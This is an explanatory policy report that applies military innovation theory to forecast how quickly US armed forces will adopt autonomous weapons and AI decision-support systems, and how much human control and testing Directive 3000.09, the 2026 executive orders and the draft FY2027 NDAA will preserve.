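# What military innovation theory predicts about how armed forces will control autonomous AI

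## What is being forecast, and the theories used

Military innovation is a major change in how an armed force plans to fight. An army that issues drones to its infantry but still plans the same attacks has not innovated in this sense. Since the 1980s, political scientists and historians have studied why armed forces make such changes in peacetime, when no battles expose the faults in existing plans. Their explanations are now relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and other countries are acquiring autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system is software that finds targets, ranks options or drafts plans for a human who decides.

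This report forecasts how fast an armed force will adopt autonomous AI systems and how much human control and testing it will keep. Human control here means the power of identified people to authorize, limit, understand and stop a system's use of force. People can have some of these powers without the others. For example, an operator may have a working stop button for a weapon whose choice of targets nobody in the unit could explain.

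Scholars disagree about how to define innovation, and much of the field counts only changes that make a force fight better. A forecaster cannot know in advance which changes will work, so this report counts changes whether or not they succeed. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck divide innovation into invention, incubation and implementation. In invention, someone devises a new technology or a new way to use an old one. In incubation, part of the force experiments with it and argues for it. In implementation, the force builds it into budgets, units, training and war plans. A successful demonstration of a drone swarm belongs to incubation, and a forecaster who mistakes it for implementation will predict adoption too early.

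### Why armed forces resist change, and four accounts of what overcomes it

Organization theory, the study of how large institutions behave, gives a fairly simple reason to expect resistance to major change. An army uses drill, fixed specialties and a ladder of promotion to get thousands of people to act together under stress. A major change makes some of those routines worthless and devalues the skills of the officers who rose through them. Those officers have a large say in whether the change happens, and they would be worse off at once, while the benefits would stay unproven until there is a war. However, armed forces pay most attention to innovation when they feel ill-prepared for a coming threat or unable to cope with a present one, which *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017), a survey of the field, describes as a natural tendency.

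On this account, officers who resist a weapon do not necessarily support safeguards. A pilot who opposes an autonomous aircraft because it threatens flying careers has no particular reason to want it well tested. Such resistance may still keep the use of force under human control for a time, simply because humans controlled it in the old way of fighting.

In 2006 the scholar Adam Grissom sorted the explanations of how armed forces overcome this inertia into four schools, which Griffin summarizes:

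- The civil-military school, which stems from Barry Posen's 1984 book on doctrine between the world wars, puts the cause outside the officer corps. Political leaders force the change, with help from unconventional officers whom Posen called mavericks.
- The interservice school traces innovation to rivalry between army, navy and air force over missions and money. Andrew Bacevich's history of the US Army in the 1950s is its usual starting point.
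- The intraservice school looks at competition between branches of one service. In Stephen Rosen's version, change comes when one side wins an internal argument about how to win the next war.
- The cultural school starts from a service's shared beliefs about what its work is and who should do it. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff held that change comes when senior leaders reshape those beliefs, when an outside shock breaks them, or when a force copies other professional militaries.

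All four theories were built mainly to explain change that starts at the top. Grissom himself complained of this, but later research gives reason for caution about change that starts from below. Griffin cites Nina Kollars's work on soldiers who armored and armed their own trucks in the field. Their networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce permanent change. Sergio Catignani found that good improvisation at low levels can even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. If a platoon adds targeting software to a commercial drone, that is therefore only weak evidence that its army is innovating.

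A larger limitation is that these schools explain whether and why a force changed, but were not designed to predict how carefully it would govern the new weapon. Using them to forecast human control also requires asking who gains and who loses authority when a safeguard is kept or removed.

### Speed and control as separate outcomes

The three measures of speed are money spent, units fielded, and the time a system takes to get from prototype to service. Each can mislead on its own. For example, a force can pay for years of research that never reaches a unit, or field thousands of drones without including them in its war plans.

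Control covers who authorizes the use of force, which reviews a weapon must pass, who tests it, and who can waive the rules. These can change independently. For example, a defense ministry could keep every review on paper while cutting the staff who do the testing, and a forecast that treated control as a single quantity would not show this change.

Some procedures count toward the measures of both speed and control, which is one reason people treat the two as opposites. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Cutting an approval step always saves time, but it also weakens control if the step was a safety check rather than a duplicate signature.

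Fast adoption can in fact go with either strong or weak control, as can slow adoption.

| | Stronger human control | Weaker human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast adoption** | Drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025: operators chose the final targets on their screens | Russia's V2U loitering munition, February 2025: reportedly selects and attacks targets with no operator involved |
| **Slow adoption** | US offensive autonomous weapons, 2012–2019: policy demanded two rounds of senior approval, and no weapon had been through them | Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s: found and attacked radar emitters without an operator choosing each one |

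The details of the Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli weapons come from *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). The placements are rough because they rest on accounts of how each weapon worked rather than on counts of spending or units. The top row is more useful because Russia and Ukraine put onboard AI into combat drones during the same war, under similar pressure and against each other's jamming. The Spiderweb drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link, prioritize targets by computer vision and detonate on their own, but operators still selected the targets. The account of the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party, and may overstate what the munition does.

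The Harpy is a less clear example. Its control was weak in that no person approved each strike, but it attacked only one kind of object, and commanders chose where and when to launch it. "Slow" in that cell refers to the spread of such weapons in general. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development."

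### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The most detailed public rule of this kind is the US Defense Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense issued the original version in November 2012. A successor signed the revised version, which is described below, in January 2023.

**Definitions.** An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The distinction depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is,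 so a weapon without modern AI can be autonomous.

**Human judgment.** Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that this does not require a human to approve every strike, and he calls the common belief that it does a myth. The Congressional Research Service reads the policy the same way. Judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon.

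The directive covers the four powers in the definition of human control unevenly. It is strictest on limits, requiring a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek further input from the operator. On understanding, it calls for controls that trained operators can readily follow and for feedback on what the system is doing. Operators must have clear procedures to deactivate system functions, but only operator-supervised weapons must let a person halt an engagement under way. The directive is loosest on authorization, because a commander's decision to launch may be the last human decision about who or what is hit.

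Every covered weapon must undergo realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, whichever purchasing route is used. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and, in systems with AI, confirm that the software can be reprogrammed quickly. Later changes to the system lead to further testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official outside the services, sets standards and approves the operational test plans of the largest programs and any others under that office's oversight. For the rest, the directive assigns testing to the military department that owns the weapon but does not specify who there must judge the results. The requirement for independent testing, judged by people who do not answer to the buying office, is therefore firmest for the largest programs, which would often not include small, cheap drones.

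Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Two of the three reviewers are civilians each time. In the first review, the reviewers mostly examine designs and plans, including a preliminary legal review and the plan for testing. In the second, they must verify that operators have been able to exercise judgment in practice, that the legal review is complete, and that someone is monitoring for changes in data or surroundings that could cause failures.

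In Horowitz and Pindyck's scheme, invention and the early part of incubation happen before either review, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or, in major programs, a later milestone. The definition of fielding covers operational use by any route, including the use of prototypes. A rapid-acquisition office, which is allowed to buy and field weapons outside the normal procedures, is therefore still subject to the second review even if it calls its product a prototype.

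**Exemptions.** The senior review is not required for:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects, not people;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
4. weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers.

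Many counter-drone defenses probably fit the second or third category, so most of the approvals Hegseth wants to shorten for them are separate from this review. The exemptions also give the services some discretion. The military department that wants a weapon submits it for review and, when the department asks, a working group of officials advises on whether review is necessary. Acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of each decision that an exemption applies, which is a formal check, but outsiders do not see the record.

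In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The waiver clause covers the approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not mention the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality, so both should still apply to a weapon fielded under a waiver. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

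Outsiders know little about how strictly the department has applied any of this. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson told reporters in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no program had met the conditions or officials had waived the process. The published evidence does not rule out waivers, which would make the review much weaker in practice than on paper.

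Congress has since added reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service lists three: notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of every waiver. According to the legislative database ETO AGORA, a waiver notice must reach the defense committees within 30 days, must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may include a classified annex. None of these laws lets Congress veto a weapon, but they give forecasters official documents to check for signs that control is weakening, although some may be classified.

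### What changed in 2023, and what has changed since

The original directive had a ten-year term, and a 2017 amendment changed only titles and references (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). By the time the term ended, the text had caused confusion inside the Pentagon. Lauren Kahn reported in Lawfare in March 2023 that some leaders there had read the senior review as a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems at all. If so, a vague safeguard slowed adoption more than intended, which is one way that speed and control become linked without anyone choosing it.

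The 2023 revision kept the directive's basic structure. It created the working group, added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, incorporated the department's ethical principles for AI and specified each office's responsibilities. Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gave routine reasons for the revision, including the requirement to reissue directives periodically. Critics agreed that the change was small but saw that as a failing. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

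A larger revision may be on the way. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, though an unannounced revision is possible.

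The memorandum's wording gives some idea of what the new directive might emphasize. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," with testing to demonstrate this. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That covers stopping a weapon, and perhaps understanding it, but not a person's prior decision to use force, and the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment." A new directive based on controllability could therefore keep strong monitoring while loosening authorization requirements. But the memorandum also insists on respect for the chain of command, which suggests authorization could remain strict. Because of the yearly review, any forecast about "compliance with 3000.09" must specify a version of the directive.

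### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The directive's vocabulary became part of a public dispute in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A contract dispute does not repeal the directive's reviews, which apply to an autonomous weapon whoever supplies its software. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore concludes too quickly that rejecting the company's limits was a clear sign that the Pentagon would not uphold meaningful safeguards.

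Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), argue that Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly talking about different things. Anthropic referred to "fully autonomous weapons," while the Pentagon uses the category "autonomous weapon systems," which includes ship defenses the navy has had since the 1980s. Horowitz and Kahn define autonomy as the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, so they think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They also doubt that large language models would currently add much inside a weapon, where narrow, testable software works better. Both worked on this policy in government, Horowitz as the official in charge, so they have some stake in defending the existing framework.

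Just Security also found the framework worth keeping but identified a gap in it. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones begin hunting for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The directive does not settle whether an operator has selected those targets. If so, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review; if not, it is autonomous and needs both approvals. A service in a hurry has an obvious reason to classify the swarm as semi-autonomous.

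Weapons are also hard to classify because their category can depend on how operators choose to use them. Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator supervising. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final call on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous as used. Under the 2023 directive, commanders may not operate or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. But on such a drone the two modes may differ only by a software setting, and outsiders would have trouble telling when someone had changed it.

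More radically, *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain (the linked programs that take a target from detection to attack) as a weapon system in its own right. Congress may also intervene. The Senate's draft defense bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

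### Why decision-support systems mostly fall outside the directive

The CSIS proposal would matter because the directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems," which is usually read to include software that recommends targets to a headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by dividing an operation into three stages. Leaders decide to start it, staffs choose targets, and units use particular weapons against them. Decision-support software works at the second stage, where people review its recommendations and pass on the approved targets. Their example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

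Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends more on where the software sits than on what it does. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritizing the targets they have selected. The testing and design rules apply to those functions inside a missile or an armed drone. They don't apply to comparable functions in a separate program at a command post, even if that program influences far more strikes than any single weapon could.

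Decision-support software is still subject to other rules. The law of war binds the commander who approves a target, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires testing and reliability for all national security AI. But the software does not need approval from the three senior officials before development or fielding, so no waiver is needed and Congress does not have to be notified of one.

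## Forecasting from civilian intervention

The civil-military school is the easiest of the four to apply to the United States in 2026, because the president, the defense secretary and a Senate committee have each put in writing what they want from military AI. Civilian intervention here includes blocking a change as well as forcing one. The theory predicts fairly clearly how such pressure affects the speed of adoption, but it predicts nothing about human control until someone has worked out what the civilians want.

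### Posen's argument

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He tried two theories on them. Organization theory explains a force's doctrine by the needs of the institution, and balance of power theory explains it by the threats the state faces. Together they give an argument in five steps:

1. Armed forces want autonomy from outsiders and as little uncertainty as possible.
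2. A settled doctrine helps with both. Units know what to train for and politicians know what to pay for, so officers keep the doctrine even after circumstances change.
3. In quiet years politicians mostly leave the officers alone, since military detail takes a long time to learn and wins few votes.
4. A growing threat changes this. Leaders who fear losing a war start to inspect the plans for it, and they overrule officers whose plans look wrong.
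5. Civilians seldom know enough to write a doctrine themselves, so they find maverick officers who do and give them money, rank and protection.

Posen found balance of power theory more useful than organization theory. A forecaster who follows him should look first at how threatened civilian leaders feel, and then at how stubborn the officers are.

In a later essay, summarized in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay 2016), Posen listed possible civilian intervention among the sources of uncertainty that armed forces face. Pressure from politicians can therefore disrupt an old routine, but it can also give officers a reason to unite in resistance. Fay's example is the 1990s, when General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed cutting the US military by 25 percent while keeping its structure and doctrine. Other military leaders objected at first, then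 accepted the cut to avoid deeper changes, and together they resisted civilian reformers for more than a decade. The reformers' failure is roughly what Posen's fourth step would predict, since the Soviet Union was gone and no rival of that size had replaced it. It also suggests that civilians who want reform achieve little when nobody fears defeat.

### British air defense in the 1930s

Posen's main case of successful intervention is the air defense of Britain. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) from 1919 to 1930, built it around strategic bombing and argued against buying fighters even after he retired. Germany's rearmament then made Britain vulnerable to attack from the air. In March 1936 the government put a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, in charge of allocating defense money, and he decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for. He reasoned that Britain had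 to survive a German knock-out blow in the first weeks and could then win a long war through its command of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper and easier to build than bombers.

Civilians supplied much of the technology too. Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London, chaired a government committee on air defense research that backed Robert Watson-Watt's work on radar. Hugh Dowding, an officer who had long advocated fighters in a service dominated by bomber advocates, took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936. He connected radar stations, ground observers and control rooms into a network that could direct fighters onto incoming bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* credits this network, along with the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters, with denying Germany control of the air over the Channel in 1940. On Posen's reading, politicians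 who feared defeat forced the change, with Dowding as their maverick officer.

Stephen Rosen objected in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that RAF officers had begun the change themselves. British airmen had run a warning and control network around London during the First World War, and the RAF kept a version of it through the 1920s, so there was already a working system for radar to improve. Dowding was hardly an outsider either. He had sat on the Air Council, the RAF's governing board, since 1930 as the member responsible for research, and it was the Air Ministry's own scientists who proposed the Tizard committee. The Hurricane prototype first flew in November 1935 and the Spitfire in early March 1936, both before Inskip took up his post. (Rosen's own theory, which credits senior officers who open new careers to their juniors, belongs to the intraservice school.)

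The dates mostly support Rosen's account of how the change began. Posen's account is stronger on its scale, because Inskip pushed the government in late 1937 to put fighters ahead of bombers. In Horowitz and Pindyck's terms, officers and government scientists handled invention and incubation, and politicians then forced implementation faster than the service would have chosen. It is therefore important to check when a program started before crediting a politician with it. The Maven targeting software was in development from 2017, so the civilian push of 2026 may explain how widely the military uses it but not why it exists.

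The case is much less informative about human control. Radar guided pilots, but they still decided when to fire, and nobody in the 1930s had to choose between fielding the network quickly and keeping a person in charge of it.

### Divided civilians and watchful officers

Posen mostly assumed that a country's civilians agreed with one another. In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), Deborah Avant examined what happens when they disagree. She treated elected leaders as employers and the armed forces as employees whom nobody can watch all the time. In Britain the cabinet normally controls Parliament, so the army has in effect one employer. Avant argued that this made the British army responsive, and that it adapted fairly well to guerrilla war in South Africa and later in Malaya.

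The US military answers to both the president and Congress, and each is wary of any arrangement that strengthens the other. Avant argues that a service in this position can follow whichever one wants what the service already prefers. President Kennedy wanted the army to take counterinsurgency seriously, but it went on preparing mainly for a conventional war in Europe and fought in Vietnam much as it had prepared to fight. Kennedy had few ways to punish the army without help from Congress.

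Kimberly Marten Zisk questioned whether officers need civilians to push them to change. *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), her study of the Soviet military from 1955 to 1991, found that senior officers watched NATO's doctrine closely and sometimes changed their own in response. When NATO began planning in the 1960s to fight with conventional weapons before resorting to nuclear ones, Soviet officers began preparing for a conventional phase too. They resisted more when a change threatened their own institution, and political leaders mattered more in those cases.

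Zisk's finding means that a rival's visible success with autonomous weapons could speed up adoption without any order from above. It also suggests that an armed force may copy a rival's weapon without whatever safeguards came with it, because officers can observe a rival's weapons and tactics but rarely see its testing or approval rules. Zisk did not study safeguards, however.

### The forecast, and what would count against it

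Adoption should speed up when civilian leaders believe existing plans cannot meet a threat and they push for change with tools officers cannot ignore, such as money, appointments and deadlines. If only one of these conditions holds, adoption should speed up modestly.

Civilian intervention theory predicts that human control will depend on what civilian leaders want. Leaders who worry about accidents, escalation or scandal will tighten it, and those who worry about losing an arms race will loosen it. The theory can therefore explain both the original Directive 3000.09, which a civilian deputy secretary issued in 2012, and any civilian decision to weaken it. Many leaders want both speed and safety, but they will probably get more of the speed they want than the safety, because a minister can count fielded systems every month, while a missing safeguard may go unnoticed until something fails.

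The theory also gives some reason to expect that when civilian leaders want speed, they will keep their own approvals longer than other people's checks. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 gives civilian officials a veto over the services, which intervening civilians would normally want to keep. Independent testers, however, can delay or embarrass them. This prediction extends Posen's argument, and neither he nor Avant tested it.

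Four kinds of evidence would count against the forecast:

- Adoption speeds up before civilians intervene, or continues at the same rate after they lose interest. That would favor Rosen or Zisk.
- Civilians who fear defeat push hard for several budget cycles, with money and appointments, and the force's units and war plans stay the same.
- Officers keep safeguards that civilians have tried to remove, and do so without needing the support of some other group of civilians.
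- Control moves in the same direction under governments that want opposite things.

This list excludes speeches and strategy documents because they show what civilians want, which is the cause in this theory. Counting them as results would make the forecast come true automatically.

### The executive branch's push for speed

The civilian push in the United States began in 2025. A presidential order made "global AI dominance" national policy, and the White House's AI Action Plan called for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth turned this policy into an instruction for the whole department to become an "AI-first" force.

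The strategy relies on the kinds of pressure that Posen's theory would identify. Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects," including one to develop ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons and one to build AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Each has a single leader, reports monthly to the deputy secretary and had six months to give a first demonstration. The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a budget review, and future funding for AI tools will depend mainly on measures of their use and effect on missions. Hegseth named no measure specifically for failures or unintended engagements.

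On control, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its makers intend. He also called for eliminating "blockers" in a list of areas including test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The end of the list refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which makes the second meaning more likely.

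The monthly "Barrier Removal Board" is probably the most important provision for a forecaster. It has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements," and Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute. Taken literally, the board's authority could therefore extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, even though the directive reserves waivers of that review to the deputy secretary. Hegseth did not specify which rule prevails. The board cannot waive statutory requirements, such as the duty to report waivers of the directive to Congress.

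The civilians Posen studied worked through maverick officers, while Hegseth has relied more on people from industry. The team he chose to remove barriers to AI is led by Stanley, an Air Force veteran. Stanley and members of the team had recently worked in the private sector, according to an official account carried by Air University. Outsiders like these do not depend on a service's promotion boards, so senior officers have less power over them. But they may know less than Dowding did about how units fight, and they may leave when the administration does.

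The White House's June order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), pushes in the same direction but gives more attention to testing. In it, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. He also told agencies to prioritize research on reliable and controllable AI, to plan for a national security test range if Congress pays for it, and to submit standard testing methods for White House review by 3 October. The order's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but not who must authorize an attack.

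Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the order as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The privacy group EPIC went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the language on civil liberties as "lip service." Small Wars Journal's description is closer to the text, because the order revokes the Biden administration's framework but also creates testing duties that the January strategy lacked. How much those duties restrain anyone will depend on the methods agencies produce, some of which may be classified.

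Official assurances are a poor guide to what these civilians want. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop." This is the myth Horowitz described, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected it for the 2012 version of the directive. Someone who believed the official would overestimate how much control the existing rules guarantee, and might mistake a new directive that only repeated the old one for a loosening.

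The early results fit a forecast of uneven acceleration. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that the military's use of AI was growing but still consisted mostly of narrow data-processing tools, and that drones still relied heavily on pilots. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects the barriers to adoption to remain difficult in peacetime or a limited war, and most of them to fall in a total war with an equal. This fits Posen's view of the role of fear. The war with Iran has not made American leaders fear for the country's survival, and the race with China has so far not led to fighting. As an example of the usual pace, Steckler notes that the Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

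Steckler also disputes the assumption that removing safeguards speeds adoption. Troops use tools they trust, so severely cutting the Pentagon's testing could discourage them from adopting new ones. If he is right, civilians who loosen control to gain speed may end up with slower adoption as well as less control.

### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defense policy, on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the main terms:

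- **Human judgment.** The department must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment." Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."
- **Design.** Systems must allow operators to supervise them, to intervene or terminate, and to take manual control through a fail-safe. They must also give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of target selection data and logic.
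- **Review and testing.** The directive's review process becomes law, with added criteria for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries."
- **Incidents.** The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The text keeps AI and autonomous systems out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

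The first provision is stricter than the directive, which tells designers to make human judgment possible. The committee would make the department responsible for ensuring that people exercise that judgment. NOTUS objects that the bill does not explain what this would look like. The objection is fair, because the design rules specify what a person must be able to do with a weapon but not how much thought must go into an attack.

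The design rules could also conflict with some of the weapons the Pentagon most wants. A main attraction of autonomous drones is that they keep working after the enemy jams their radio links, when nobody can supervise them or take manual control. The final wording, or the department's interpretation of it, would have to establish whether limits set before launch satisfy the rules.

Most of this language came from Democrats. It largely follows a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and it takes substantial parts from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced four days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

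None of these provisions appears to be law yet, and there was no public report of a final act by early December 2026. Senate Democrats, whose party is behind the safeguards, helped to delay them in July by blocking the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported for Time that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it before sending it to the Senate. The Senate's text was still the committee draft in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The chambers have to agree on one text, so any of the provisions could still change or be dropped.

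### When the president and Congress want different things

In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, but both want to adopt autonomy and AI quickly. The Senate committee responsible for the NDAA urged the department to "maximize uses" of both, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the committee's draft also calls for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed." In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technologies. The committee proposed about $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request for priorities that include drones and counter-drone weapons. A service that wanted to go slowly would find little support in either branch, so Avant's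 theory gives no reason to lower the forecast speed of adoption.

The disagreement is over who may change the safeguards. The defense secretary can now rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress's approval and only has to notify it. If the committee's text became law, a new directive could not drop the review and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, unless Congress wrote a waiver into the law. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts humans at the center of decisions to use force.

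Until Congress acts, program managers work under two sets of instructions. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a framework written for them by Courtney, a Navy officer, sets Hegseth's demand for "wartime speeds" beside binding terms in the previous year's defense act. Avant's theory predicts that program managers and their services will use the leeway this gives them to do what they already prefer. Most will probably favor the secretary's instructions, because he tracks projects every month and can move money between them, while Congress mostly learns about problems later and from the department's own reports. Senator Ruben Gallego, for instance, wrote to Hegseth asking what was going into the new directive and told NOTUS soon afterward that he had received no reply.

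If the division continues, the formal reviews will therefore most likely survive, but the services will apply them more loosely. The loosening should be greatest where outsiders see least, such as in decisions that a weapon is exempt from review. The testing provision shows how the same thing could happen even after Congress legislates. The committee gave new duties to the testing office, which Congress created, in the same year that the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. A law that assigns tests to an office without the staff to run them would strengthen control formally but not in practice.

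The executive branch can also proceed without new legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, about the planned headquarters for the military's drones. According to the memo, the Pentagon intends to consult Congress on the powers the command needs, but if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Delay in Congress therefore hinders the safeguards more than adoption, since the secretary can start a program with existing powers but only Congress can prevent a secretary from weakening or removing the review.

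Avant's mechanism could also work in favor of control. A service that dislikes a particular weapon could use Congress's rules to delay it by demanding every test and signature, just as the army used its independence in the 1960s to avoid counterinsurgency. The safeguards would then have a strong defender inside the military, but only for weapons the service did not want.

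## Forecasting from competition between and within the services

Armed services compete both with one another and internally. These two kinds of competition seem to give opposite forecasts of how quickly the services will change, but both can be right. A service that fears losing a mission to a rival may field a new weapon within a few years. Rebuilding the force around that weapon is much harder, and may take more than twenty years if the service has to raise a new generation of commanders.

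### The Navy's ballistic missile submarines

The usual example of interservice competition is Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. President Eisenhower's defense policy in the 1950s relied on nuclear weapons, which favored the Air Force and its bombers. The Navy was divided about how to respond. According to Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021), many officers feared that an expensive missile system would take money from shipbuilding. The Navy's position changed after Admiral Arleigh Burke became its head in 1955. Defense officials had limited the country to four large missile programs, so the Navy needed a partner. The Air Force refused, but the Army accepted. The Navy set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, which later left the Army's program to build a smaller solid-fuel missile that was safer on a submarine. The first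 Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960.

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known study of the program in 1972. According to the Atlantic Council's summary, fear of the Soviet Union and competition with the Army and Air Force were among the main reasons development stayed on course. In *Turf battles*, a letter responding to a 2008 magazine article, Sapolsky went further and called rivalry the solution to most important defense problems. He argued that services competing for a mission reveal information about each other that "jointness," or organized cooperation, suppresses. Rivalry also gives civilians leverage over the generals and admirals because, according to an essay published by CSIS, at least some military leaders will side with the civilians when the services disagree and strengthen their case before Congress.

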